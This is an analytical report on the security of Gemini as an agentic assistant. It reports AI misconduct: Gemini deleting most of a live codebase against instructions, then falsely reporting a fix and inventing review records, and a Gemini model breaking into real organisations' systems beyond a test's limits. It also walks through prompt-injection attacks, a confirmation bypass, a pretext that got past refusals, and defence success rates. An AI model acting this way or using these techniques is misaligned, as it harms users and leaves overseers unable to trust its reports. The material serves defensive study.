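
| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
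| Very likely (2.4 or more) | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely (1.8 to 2.4) | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely (1.2 to 1.8) | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (0.6 to 1.2) | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely (below 0.6) | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

Nassi and colleagues rate the financial impact of the opened window as negligible and the operational impact as minor, since the user can close the window. They rate the safety impact as severe because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy impact as critical because someone could photograph the user at home. They therefore rate the overall impact as critical.

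The next table gives the six likelihood factors, with the scores before and after the defences that the researchers propose.

| Factor | What the original attack needs | Score | Score with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or smartphone | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | The computing skills of a graduate | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | The target's email address | 2 | 0 |
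| Preparation time | Less than a day | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | A common request, such as asking about events | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 2.5 | 1.17 |

The original scores add up to 15, and 15 divided by 6 is 2.5, which counts as very likely. In the matrix, a very likely attack with a critical impact is a critical risk.

This result is borderline. The risk would fall to very high if one factor scored a point lower, which would bring the average to 2.33, or if the privacy rating were no worse than the safety rating. The attack would still be serious in either case, so the exact label matters less than what the score leaves out. None of the six factors covers whether the user has a motorised window connected to Google Home, and few people have one. "Very likely" means that the attack is easy to carry out against someone who does. It is not an estimate of how often such attacks will happen,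 and the study reports demonstrations rather than success rates.

Averaging also lets easy factors offset hard ones, even though an attacker has to meet every requirement. For example, an attack that needs information nobody outside Google can get is impossible, however cheap the equipment.

### What the 73% figure shows

Nassi and colleagues conclude that 73% of the threats they analysed pose a high to critical risk, but they list 10 of 14 scenarios in that range, which is 71%. They may have counted the Zoom attack twice because they tried it both by invitation and by email, which would give 11 of 15, or 73%.

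A larger problem is that the range is broad enough to include turning on someone's lights. This counts as a high risk because even a trivial physical change in the home is moderate on the safety scale, and the matrix rates any very likely attack with a moderate impact as high. If the lights and the boiler were rated medium, the share would drop to 8 of 14 (57%).

Other ratings look too low. The study rates the impact of deleting a random calendar event as minor because the user can reschedule it, but a user who doesn't notice the deletion might miss a hospital appointment. False information in memory gets the lowest rating. The paper's text describes its impact as minor, which would make the risk medium, but the scoring table lists the impact as negligible.

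The 73% figure also covers more than unauthorised actions. The first four scenarios are mainly content harms, in which Gemini gives the user false, abusive or unwanted content. Of the other ten, eight are rated high or above. The overall finding that most of these attacks were serious and easy to carry out therefore still holds, even if the method can't justify a figure as precise as 73%.

The lower ratings after mitigation are much less certain. Nassi and colleagues assume that an attacker facing all their proposed defences would need a cluster of specialised processors, expert knowledge of AI, details of how the defences work and several months of preparation. This lowers the average to 1.17 (7 divided by 6), which counts as unlikely. The impact of an opened window stays critical, so its risk falls only to medium, and no scenario is rated higher. But these scores are forecasts, because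 the researchers did not attack a version of Gemini with the defences in place. The average is also just under the boundary of 1.2, so one extra point on any factor would return the opened window to high risk.

Nassi and colleagues invented the scenarios, adapted the scale and did the scoring themselves, and they argue that the industry underestimates the risk. Independent scorers might have disagreed, particularly about impact. The researchers responsibly attacked only their own accounts. This hardly weakens the evidence that the attacks worked on Google's live products, but it means nobody tested whether an unsuspecting user would notice something odd in time to stop an attack.

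Google's response was inconsistent. In the statement it asked the researchers to include in the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although it had received videos of them working. They were theoretical only in the sense that nobody had used them against a real victim. In the same statement, Google described a high-priority effort that added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected instructions. Google said it had retested the original attacks and many variations, but it published no results.

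### A "yes" to a question the user did not understand

Or Yair, one of the study's three researchers, then tested Google's new defences for the security firm SafeBreach. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (SafeBreach, 2026) describes how he planted instructions in message notifications that a user might ask Gemini to read aloud, such as those from WhatsApp and Slack. An attacker could use any app that can display a notification on the phone.

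The old method of waiting for a "thanks" now failed every time. Yair found another method that reproduced most of the earlier results, including opening a window, turning on a boiler and streaming the user's video through Zoom. Unlike the first study's method, it could also make Gemini save false information to its long-term memory, schedule a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m., and attribute a fake message to one of the user's real contacts, even if the attacker didn't know the contact's name.

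For actions that needed approval, the method relied on the user saying "yes" to a different question. Yair inferred that Google's check looked at Gemini's last output and the user's reply, and allowed the action if the reply made sense as consent. During the attack, Gemini's output contained both a request for permission that the user did not understand or did not hear and a harmless question that the user did understand. When the user said "yes" to the harmless question, the check accepted the reply as permission for the action.

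SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025. Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved classifier, a program that detects injected instructions, had stopped the attacks. *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the fix required no app update and that the researchers found no evidence of real attacks.

Yair's results are a reason to doubt the first study's lower ratings. He reported the new method less than two months after Google's statement about its defences, and he says he found it by trial and error, without a cluster of processors. However, Google may not have adopted every defence that Nassi and colleagues proposed. Yair also already knew the system well, so an ordinary criminal might have taken much longer.

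### Mistakes with no attacker

When an assistant makes a harmful mistake by itself, the evidence is usually one person's account. Researchers can plan and film an attack, but an accidental action typically becomes known when a user complains, and outsiders can't see Gemini's records.

Some users complain that AI assistants send messages without their approval. The Asia Business Daily's *I Never Sent That* describes a user in South Korea who says that Gemini suddenly offered to send someone a declaration, asked for confirmation, and sent it immediately after the user replied, "Why would you send that?" Google responded that the user may have selected "Yes" on the confirmation screen. Other users told similar stories, including one in which Gemini tried to call the National Human Rights Commission. The article presents these as users' claims, and the attempted calls and messages may have been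 stopped before they went through.

Workalizer's *Critical Gemini AI Error* describes a more damaging message. A user was drafting a private text about a medical situation when Gemini allegedly skipped the confirmation and sent the draft to the user's manager. This is weak evidence, since the page is a software vendor's retelling of a post in a Google support forum. The complaint in both cases was that Gemini sent a message at all. Neither clearly involved a mix-up between two contacts like the one in Díaz and colleagues' example of the two Mikes.

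Gemini could send a message that the user only meant to discuss, because drafting and sending can happen in the same conversation. In an example from Google's *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, a user asks for a congratulations message, has Gemini turn it into a haiku and then tells Gemini to send it. Google says users can ask in any way that feels "natural and conversational". This is convenient, but Gemini has to work out from ordinary language whether the user is still discussing a message or wants it sent.

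The clearest report of deletion involves software development. Rambler's *ИИ Google удалил 30 000 строк кода и сломал сервис, которым управлял*, a Russian news report based on The Register's coverage of a developer's Reddit post, describes how Gemini 3.5 reorganised a live application. The developer had told it to preserve the existing functions, but it proposed changes to 340 files that added about 400 lines of code and removed 28,745, including templates for an online shop. The service was down for 33 minutes, until the developer restored the earlier version by hand.

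Gemini then reported that it had fixed the problem. According to the developer, it had also created records of consultations that never took place, which made the changes look reviewed. Gemini later stated that it had invented the records to satisfy the project's rules, although a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be invented too. The account comes from only one developer, and a coding agent has different tools from an assistant that manages someone's email. Still, it shows why users need a way to check results other than the assistant's own report, which can also be wrong.

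According to PhoneArena, Gemini set alarms and timers correctly but reported to users that the action had failed, because it stopped waiting for a confirmation signal from the phone's clock app. Google acknowledged the problem. A user who believes the message might set a second alarm, which is a nuisance at worst. With a payment, the same error could lead the user or the assistant to pay twice.

Díaz and colleagues describe an accidental purchase caused by a misread button, but only as a hypothetical example. An assistant could make this mistake even if it knew exactly what the user wanted, so a clearer request would not prevent it.

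AI agents have also misjudged or ignored the limits of security tests. Khaleej Times' *Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Gemini model guessed login details and got into systems at three real organisations that it took to be part of a test. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that in October 2026 agents repeatedly tried to attack the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The research company Trajectory Labs identified the agents as Gemini, but Epoch AI did not verify which models were involved. Neither incident involved a consumer assistant working with someone's personal accounts.

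### When permission counts as authorisation

In the invitation study, Gemini was able to open the window because the user had given it permission by connecting it to Google Home. The user still did not authorise the opening, because authorisation depends on what the user wanted Gemini to do on that occasion.

Users also authorise steps that they never mention. Someone who asks Gemini why their electricity bill is $389 would expect it to search their email, but not to change their rate plan. A reasonable test is whether the user would have agreed to the action if the assistant had shown it to them just before taking it. The timing matters because people can change their minds. A user who would have accepted a 5 a.m. flight when the assistant booked it authorised the booking, even if they later regret it.

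Broad requests make this test harder to apply. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click Agentic Browser Attack Can Delete Entire Google Drive Using Crafted Emails* (2025) describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in assistant. The user asks Comet to check their email and complete their recent "organization tasks". A stranger has sent an email politely asking for a clean-up of the user's Google Drive, and Comet moves real files to the trash without the user's confirmation.

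When the user told the assistant to do the tasks in their email, they presumably meant tasks that they had agreed to do, or that came from people with some say over their files. The clean-up was one of the tasks in their email, so it could be argued that they authorised it, but they would surely have refused if Comet had shown them the list of files first. Letting the assistant choose the tasks did not give every stranger with their email address the right to add one.

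The Hacker News reports that the attack used no prompt injection, perhaps because the email contained no obvious attempt to override the user. It was still an indirect injection by the usual definition. It would be hard for a detector to recognise, like the instructions in Miggo's calendar attack, because the same wording would be acceptable from a colleague.

A "yes" authorises an action only if the user knows what they are agreeing to. The user in SafeBreach's attack had agreed only to a harmless question. The South Korean user, by contrast, understood the question. If their account is correct, Gemini treated an objection as consent, and the message was plainly unauthorised. If they accidentally pressed "Yes", as Google's reply suggests they might have, it was reasonable for Gemini to send the message, even though the user did not want it sent.

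Standing permissions approve a whole class of actions in advance. A user who marks adding groceries to a cart as "Always allow" has agreed to the usual milk and bread, but probably not to forty bottles of champagne, although a shop may sell both as groceries. Spending limits can also let through purchases the user doesn't want. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a rule that blocks any purchase over $500 and requires confirmation for those between $100 and $500. This rule would allow a mistaken purchase of $60. Accepting some risk of small mistakes in exchange for fewer questions does not mean the user wanted the item.

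A standing permission is also weak evidence of consent if the user doesn't know about it. Android Authority's *Gemini is spooking Google Maps' users by chiming in on chats uninvited* (2026) reports that Gemini responded to some users' background conversations even though they had turned off the usual voice activation. A possible cause was a separate setting for hands-free access in the driving modes of Google Maps and Waze, which Google may have switched on by default. If so, the software had permission to listen, but these users had not knowingly given it, and their passengers had even less chance to agree.

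One mistaken "yes" can also create a standing permission. In SafeBreach's demonstration, a single answer was enough to schedule a daily reading of the user's messages. Each later run would follow a task in the user's own account, without asking the user again. Asking before each run would give the user another chance to notice the mistake, but it would also remove much of the reason for scheduling a task. A list of active tasks showing when and how the user approved each one would be less disruptive, provided the assistant cannot write the approval records itself.

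## Deliberate misuse by the user

Confirmation prompts stop a harmful action only if the user objects to it, and a user who intends harm will approve every step. The person at risk is then someone else, such as the recipient of a fraudulent message or a former partner whose movements the user wants to track.

A chatbot can help with a harmful plan by giving advice or writing text. Someone advertising a flat that doesn't exist could ask it for a convincing listing and a polite request for a deposit. They would still have to post the listing, find people who need a flat and answer their questions. An assistant with a browser and a connected mailbox could do most of that work.

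| Misuse | What a chatbot can do | What an assistant with tools could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk messages | Write a message | Find the addresses, send each person a different version and answer the replies |
| Scraping (copying large amounts of material from websites) | Explain how to write a program for it | Open the pages and copy the details into a spreadsheet |
| Fraudulent purchases | Describe how online orders work | Place the orders with someone else's card |
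| Profiles of named people | Suggest where to look | Search, read the results and compile a file |

The last column shows what the tools make possible, which is more than Gemini would do. According to Google, the upfront checks that block spam and scraping also cover bulk messaging and the manipulation of online platforms. These activities usually involve large volumes, which makes them easier to recognise. But compiling a file on one person may take only a dozen searches, and someone preparing for a job interview might run the same ones.

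The model may also refuse, but Gupta and colleagues found that models sometimes use tools to carry out requests that they refuse in chat. Completing a fraud still takes much more than a single unsafe tool call. If a job takes thirty steps and each has an independent 95% chance of succeeding, the assistant will finish it only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). At 99% per step, it will finish about 74% of the time. A more reliable model can therefore do more harm even if it refuses just as often.

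### What Google has caught people doing with Gemini

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which regularly reports on how spies and criminals use AI, found in January 2025 that state-backed groups used models such as Gemini to fix code and research software weaknesses. The groups mostly failed to get past the safeguards, according to Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience*.

By November 2025, at least one group had got around an AI assistant's refusal by lying about its purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes hackers linked to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. Gemini declined. The hackers then claimed to be taking part in a "capture-the-flag" contest, in which people practise hacking legally, and Gemini gave them information they could use in the attack. They later used the same excuse for phishing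 and other tasks. The questions would have been harmless coming from a real contestant, as Google points out, and Gemini had only the hackers' word that they were contestants.

Later reports link Gemini more closely to real attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers who used Gemini to research a set of accounts and soon afterwards targeted all of them. The May edition (2026) covers groups that used Gemini to build their own tools. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) summarises the September report, and Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) covers the November one. The table refers to hacking groups by the code names security researchers give them.

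| Google's report | Who | What they used Gemini for | Result or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | TEMP.Zagros, backed by Iran | Research for malware, while posing as a student | The group pasted in its server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign |
| February 2026 | UNC6418, origin unknown | Finding login details and email addresses | Phishing against all of these accounts soon followed |
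| February 2026 | Temp.HEX, based in China | Compiling details about individuals, including people in Pakistan | Google saw no direct use of the research, but the group later went after similar targets |
| February 2026 | APT42, backed by Iran | Inventing a persona to suit a target's biography | Google disabled the group's accounts and other resources |
| May 2026 | APT27, linked to China | Writing software that probably manages a network for hiding where attacks come from | Google inferred the purpose from details in the software |
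| September 2026 | An unnamed spy group linked to China | Designing an automated system for break-ins | Google saw only attempts to build it |
| November 2026 | A commercial contractor | Building a platform to run more than 100,000 social media accounts | The number is what the platform was designed for, not a count of active accounts |

The November report also covers a separate platform for influencing political opinion, mainly in Europe and the Middle East. The platform used Gemini alongside other AI services to create fake people and distribute their posts, Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*. According to Riley, its prompts included instructions to add camera flaws so that the generated photos would look like smartphone pictures.

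These cases show that determined people can get useful work out of Gemini, but not how often they succeed. In these accounts, Google describes only the misuse it detected and doesn't say how many people tried or how many requests Gemini refused. Some attempts failed. For example, Gemini did not comply when UNC795, another group based in China, tried to create capabilities that broke Google's rules. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that no state-backed group had gained abilities that fundamentally changed the threat.

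The cases are weaker evidence about personal assistants because most of these groups used Gemini to answer questions or write code, or called it from their own software. Google does not describe them connecting a mailbox and having Gemini work through it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers the company's Claude models, includes surveillance, scams and fraud among its seven areas of harm. Ordinary users are more likely to attempt these than to manage a network of hacked routers.

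### Attack systems built on other models

In the most widely reported case from November 2026, Google found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security update, worked out which weakness the update had fixed, wrote an attack against it and ran the attack without human approval. The attack could work against any site that had not installed the update. Riley reports that exploit_agent was connected to several leading models and to others that ran locally, but doesn't name any of them, so Gemini may not have been involved. Two months earlier, Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system of this kind against real targets.

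Google's other examples also lack a confirmed link to Gemini. In May, it reported the first attack it believed AI had helped develop against a previously unknown software flaw, but it did not think the attackers had used Gemini. In the September report, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot, which Help Net Security does not name, to plan and run a campaign that stole thousands of login details in under six hours.

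This distinction matters for prevention because Google can close a Gemini account but can't withdraw a model that runs on an attacker's own computer. exploit_agent therefore shouldn't be treated as evidence that Gemini's safeguards failed. AI also doesn't always help attackers. Kumari reports that automated attacks can leave traces that make them easier to detect, and that AI-written attack code doesn't always work.

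### Other people in the user's mailbox

A user can harm other people with information that those people willingly shared. Suppose a man has ten years of email from a former partner. One message mentions her gym class on Thursdays, another gives her sister's address, and a third describes a complaint against her at work. She told him these things for different reasons, but an assistant could combine them into a timetable of her week and a list of ways to put pressure on her.

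A user who has Gemini search his mailbox to track someone already has the right to read each message, so access controls don't stop him. Google's use policy forbids tracking people without their consent, but to enforce this, Gemini would have to recognise what he was doing. The question "Where does Anna usually go on Thursdays?" could come from a stalker or from a friend planning a surprise party. Anna isn't notified of the question and can't delete her old messages from someone else's mailbox.

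Hackers already exploit the information that one person's account contains about others. TechRadar's *COLD RELIC remains an active threat* describes a Russian state-backed group that broke into an organisation's cloud accounts and took its files and employee lists. A year later, the group posed as one of the employees to attack a second organisation. It collects contact lists, résumés and event schedules to make these approaches convincing. The article doesn't mention an AI assistant, so the group could evidently do this without one.

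Language models can make such collections easier to use. am730's *Google威脅情報告*, a Hong Kong news report, says that attackers linked to China have used language models to turn stolen data into intelligence reports, but doesn't name the models. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report describes another case, in which an attacker asked a model for the exact make of a target's computer and for photos of the target using it. There is much less information about misuse by jealous partners or vindictive colleagues, because Google's threat reports concentrate on spies and organised criminals.

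### Compared with ordinary software

Spammers could send bulk email long before language models existed, and ordinary programs can copy websites, so an assistant arguably adds convenience but very little risk. Google's findings about hackers partly support this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* quotes Google's November report as finding that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same". The new problem is their speed and scale. John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, similarly says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly still go after known weaknesses.

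Speed and scale can still make a large difference. Suppose a fraudster poses as a recruiter and writes to *n* members of a professional association. If preparation takes *s* minutes and each message takes another *c* minutes, the total time is *s* + *cn* minutes. The figures in the table are invented to show how the methods compare.

| | By hand | Mail-merge software | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
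| Preparation (*s*) | None | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Time per person (*c*) | 30 minutes | Almost none | 2 minutes of checking |
| Total for 1 person | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 32 minutes |
| Total for 200 people | 100 hours | 2 hours | About 7 hours |
| Skill | Research and fluent writing | Basic use of a spreadsheet | Describing the task and getting past refusals |
| Main cost | Labour | A list of addresses | Access to a good model |
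| Message | Refers to the person's own work | Same text with a different name | Refers to the person's own work |

Mail-merge software is the fastest way to message 200 people, but every recipient gets nearly the same message. A person can tailor each message but can't write many. The assistant can write many tailored messages, and under these assumptions it saves time from the second recipient onwards. If Google's checks on bulk messaging work, they will remove most of this advantage at 200 recipients but perhaps not at five.

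AI probably helps attackers most when they lack skills or don't speak the victim's language. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, argues in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that AI lowers the barriers for everyday cybercriminals, while well-resourced governments keep an edge in long, sophisticated operations.

Cost still limits misuse. Google considers the price of access to the best models and computers one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security. Some attackers avoid this cost by stealing a company's cloud login and running models on its account. Kumari reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day.

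The objection is weakest when the assistant analyses a mailbox. Ordinary search can find every email that contains Anna's name, but it can't infer from a remark about a late train and another about a yoga teacher that she is probably out on Thursday evenings. A person could work this out by reading ten years of messages, but most would give up. An assistant may therefore save a great deal of work even when there is only one target. It may also confuse two people called Anna and direct the user to the wrong one.

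### An intruder with the user's assistant

Someone who takes over an account or picks up an unlocked phone may also gain control of the assistant. The assistant receives the intruder's instructions as the user's own requests, so defences that separate the user's requests from untrusted content don't help. Any confirmation question on that device also goes to the intruder.

Malware has already used AI tools installed on a victim's computer. QUIETVAULT, which the Google Threat Intelligence Group observed in real operations and described in a November 2025 report, steals login tokens from software developers. It then uses the AI tools on the machine to search for other secrets, and copies the results to a public page. Those tools were made for programmers, but an intruder could use a consumer assistant with access to someone's email in much the same way.

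Other malware connects to an AI model through access the attacker supplies, so the victim need not have used an assistant. PROMPTSPY, which runs on Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the buttons and text on the screen. Gemini replies with the places to tap or swipe, and the malware carries out the gestures. PROMPTSPY can also record and replay the victim's PIN or lock pattern. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May that Google had disabled the attacker's resources and had found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store.

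How much an assistant helps an intruder depends on how long the intruder has access. The group COLD RELIC got past one target's login protection by sending hundreds of approval requests until the target accepted one, then downloaded everything in the organisation's cloud storage. With that much access, an assistant would mostly have saved the group time reading the files. Someone who has a colleague's unlocked phone for three minutes might gain more, because they could ask the assistant where the tax returns are or have it act through another connected service.

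### Penalties and the privacy cost of finding misuse

Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse. When it confirms a violation, it notifies the user in the product, by email or both. If a user repeatedly violates the rules, Google can restrict their access to its AI products, their whole Google account or both. Users can appeal account restrictions.

Google described a milder practice on 30 November 2026, in a statement quoted by NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?* It said it normally warns a Gemini user first and then disables only that service. The statement followed complaints about a developer who had lost access to his whole account. Google said a system for detecting hijacked accounts had suspended the account by mistake and that his use of AI was unrelated.

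Some users remain worried about losing their accounts. TechRadar's *I'm not risking my Gmail account* reports claims on Reddit that people received warnings for uploading photos of themselves or editing pictures of their own children. These claims are unverified, but an honest user could lose twenty years of email if Google wrongly closed their account, while a professional abuser may lose very little. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described one group linked to China that tried to register paid AI accounts automatically, and another that pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

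Ubergizmo's *Google Gemini AI Exploited In Massive International Cybercrime Scam* (2026) reports that Google has also taken legal action against Outsider Enterprise, an alleged Chinese cybercrime network that it accuses of using Gemini in a scam. A lawsuit can target the people behind the accounts, though it may be hard to enforce if they are in another country.

Finding misuse can also require Google to examine the private activity of many honest users. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant and one in 10,000 of them misuses it. A detector that catches 95% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 9,500 misusers and about 100,000 honest people. If reviewers checked every flagged account, they would read the chats of more than ten honest people for each misuser. Google's real rates may be quite different, but the problem arises whenever misuse is rare.

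Reading chats can be useful, as when TEMP.Zagros revealed its server's address and encryption key in its chats. Google may not need to read as much to detect bulk abuse, because software can count the messages an account sends and flag a thousand in an hour without showing any of them to a reviewer. Counting messages won't reveal that a man is compiling a file on his former partner, and a reviewer who opens the chat to protect her will see the private details he has collected.

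## What the safeguards do and how well they work

A safeguard can be a fixed rule or a judgement by a model. A fixed rule, such as a spending limit in ordinary code, gives the same result whatever the assistant has read. A model can judge situations that no rule covers, but it makes mistakes and attackers can fool it.

Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a demonstration in which a customer with a $149 order tells an AI support agent to refund $10,000. A prompt injection may override an instruction to the agent never to refund more than the order's value. A check outside the agent that compares the refund with the order's value blocks the $10,000 refund every time, but it would approve a $149 refund to someone who never returned the goods. Google Cloud recommends combining fixed rules with a model's judgement to prevent the worst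 outcomes while keeping agents useful.

### The electricity bill and Google's layers

Google's November 2026 account of Gemini's protections follows the $389 electricity bill through several layers.

| Layer | Main risk it addresses | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machines (Agent Compute Engine) | Damage from code or web pages spreading beyond the task | Fixed separation |
| Checks on incoming content | Hidden instructions, which can cause content or usage harms | Models |
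| Outbound link rules | Disclosure of private data through web addresses | Fixed rules, plus Google's service for spotting unsafe sites |
| Policy Guardian | Destructive commands and file changes | Fixed rules for routine cases, a model for doubtful ones |
| Action Safety Agent | Unauthorised or abusive actions on websites and in apps | Probably a model, then the user for high-impact actions |
| User takeover | Exposure or misuse of passwords | The user |

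Hardware separates Gemini's cloud machine from others, so if a program on it goes wrong, the damage should stay on that machine. This isolation doesn't limit what Gemini can do on the utility's website, where it is signed in as the customer. The isolation also can't fully cover tasks in which Gemini clicks and types in apps on the user's own Mac.

Before the planning model receives any email, page or file, separate classifiers scan it for hidden instructions. A fake promotional email, for example, might contain instructions to send the user's private details to an outside link. The model then has its own checks, which should help it treat the material as information rather than instructions. But an attacker may be able to mislead the model without instructions. For example, a forged bill with the wrong peak hours could lead Gemini to blame the wrong appliance.

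If Gemini follows the hidden instructions, the outbound rules still restrict which web addresses it can open or send information to. They don't depend on detecting the attack, so clever wording doesn't help the attacker. The rules address one of Willison's three conditions for data theft, the ability to communicate externally, but they don't obviously cover other ways of getting data out, such as the calendar event in Miggo's attack. Google doesn't say which addresses the rules allow, and an attacker might be able to collect data through a permitted site, for example by having Gemini post it in a public comment.

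Gemini next writes programs to extract the figures from the bills. Policy Guardian inspects each command, file edit and script before it runs. Fixed rules handle routine operations, and a model checks doubtful ones against the user's request and the session history. Policy Guardian can block a command, ask the user or send Gemini feedback so that it tries a safer approach.

This layer mainly guards against Gemini's own mistakes. Google is concerned that Gemini may try an unsafe shortcut when a step fails, such as changing files outside the task's folder. Such a check might not have saved the developer who lost 28,745 lines of code, because those lines were inside the project that Gemini was supposed to change. A program that is safe to run can also produce wrong results, for example by matching the household's usage with the wrong hours.

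If Gemini then tried to switch the rate plan, the Action Safety Agent would compare the switch with the user's request and the steps so far, and pause for confirmation. Google says this check applies even where the user has chosen "Always allow". The check is probably weakest when the request is vague, such as "Sort out our electricity bill", which could reasonably include changing the plan. Google doesn't say whether the record of earlier steps includes text that Gemini has read. If it does, hidden instructions could reach this check as well.

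The user takes over at the sign-in page, so Gemini never needs the password. Saved logins remain in the remote browser until the user clears them, which could give a later task access that the user has forgotten about. A user might also type a password into a fake sign-in page if Gemini has followed a bad link.

Google designs each layer on the assumption that another may miss something. If three checks each missed 10% of attacks, and their misses were independent, only 0.1% of attacks would get past all three. In practice, the misses are unlikely to be independent, because an instruction that looks like ordinary work could fool several models at once. Before launch, Google's staff planted hidden instructions in documents, emails and web pages and tested whether Gemini would leak data or bypass confirmations. Google's account includes no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the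 layers work.

### What changed after June 2025

In June 2025, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described five layers around the Gemini 2.5 models:

- classifiers that remove emails and files containing malicious instructions
- reminders in the prompt to do the user's task and ignore instructions in the content
- removal of outside images and suspicious links from answers
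- confirmation of certain actions, such as deleting a calendar event
- notices telling users that Gemini had stopped an attack

Most of these layers controlled what Gemini read or displayed. Blocking outside images, for instance, closed the route that EchoLeak used in Microsoft's Copilot. By November 2026, Gemini could also run code and operate websites, and Google had added isolation, command inspection, a separate check on actions and the browser handover.

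Google's link protections also expanded. The 2025 account covers links in Gemini's answers, while the 2026 rules cover addresses that Gemini itself opens, which is how data got out in Tenable's attack on the Browsing Tool. The 2026 account doesn't list reminders in the prompt or notices to users as separate layers, but Google may still use them.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.0

Google has published much more detail about tests of the underlying models. Shi and colleagues used three automated methods to find text that would make Gemini leak private data:

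- **Actor-Critic** uses one model to propose the planted text and another to suggest improvements, based on how likely the target is to make the attacker's tool call.
- **Beam Search** starts with a plain request for the data and adds random tokens, keeping those that make the tool call more likely.
- **Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP)** rewrites the text in ordinary language and keeps the most promising versions. It needs only the target's replies, not its probabilities, so it is closer to what an outsider could do.

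The private data was a passport number, a US social security number or a password-reset token. The attacker's text arrived in an email or a calendar event, either as plain text or as JSON, a structured data format. These combinations gave 12 scenarios, and the researchers tested the planted text on 500 unseen conversations in each.

Against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences, TAP's best attack text succeeded more than 94% of the time in nine of the 12 scenarios. Its lowest success rate was 12.4%, for password-reset tokens in JSON emails, but Beam Search reached 86.4% in the same scenario. So a model that resists one method may still be easy to attack with another. Creating a highly successful text cost less than $10.

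Shi and colleagues then tested eight defences in one scenario, the theft of a passport number through a plain-text calendar event. They developed the text of the fixed attacks against an undefended model before switching the defence on, and developed the text of the adaptive attacks with the defence already in place. The table gives the success rate of the most successful of the three attack methods. Without a defence, that rate was 100%.

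| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | The prompt describes injections before the content arrives | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Markers run through the content, and the prompt says not to trust it | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Another model rewrites the content | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | The prompt says, after the content, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
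| Perplexity filter | A program flags statistically unusual text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | The same model checks for an attack | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Another model compares the response with the content | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Another model compares the response with the user's request only | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Published defences have generally protected less well in adaptive tests than in fixed ones, but two defences in the table seem to show the opposite. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the adaptive attack methods poor feedback, so the methods miss stronger attack text that exists. A real attacker could use fixed or adaptive attacks, so the higher attack success rate is the safer guide. For the retrieved-data classifier, that is 68.2% rather than 14.8%.

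The user-instruction classifier did best. It never sees the attacker's text, so that text can't influence it directly. The test was also easy for it, because the user had asked for a summary and the assistant was trying to rewrite a calendar event. Shi and colleagues caution that the classifiers and the warning may work less well against more complex attacks. The attack on Perplexity's Comet browser would be a harder case, because the user had asked for help with organisation tasks and the stranger's email described such a task.

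The warning can also block actions the user wants. An instruction never to reveal private information would stop the assistant from giving an airline the user's passport number, even when the user wants it to.

### Training Gemini 2.5 to resist

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on them. For Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues generated many conversations involving tools and fictional private data, then added thousands of successful attacks. They trained Gemini on responses in which the model ignored the planted instructions and did what the user had asked. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses.

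The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, to test whether the resistance would carry over. The next table compares the success of adaptive attacks targeting a passport number on the two Flash models, with no other defences.

| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
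| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%. They appear to mean percentage points, because the average of the six rates fell from 89.4% to 42.1%, a proportional reduction of about 53%. The average is less important than the success rate of the best attack, because an attacker would choose that one. In the calendar scenario, the best attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time.

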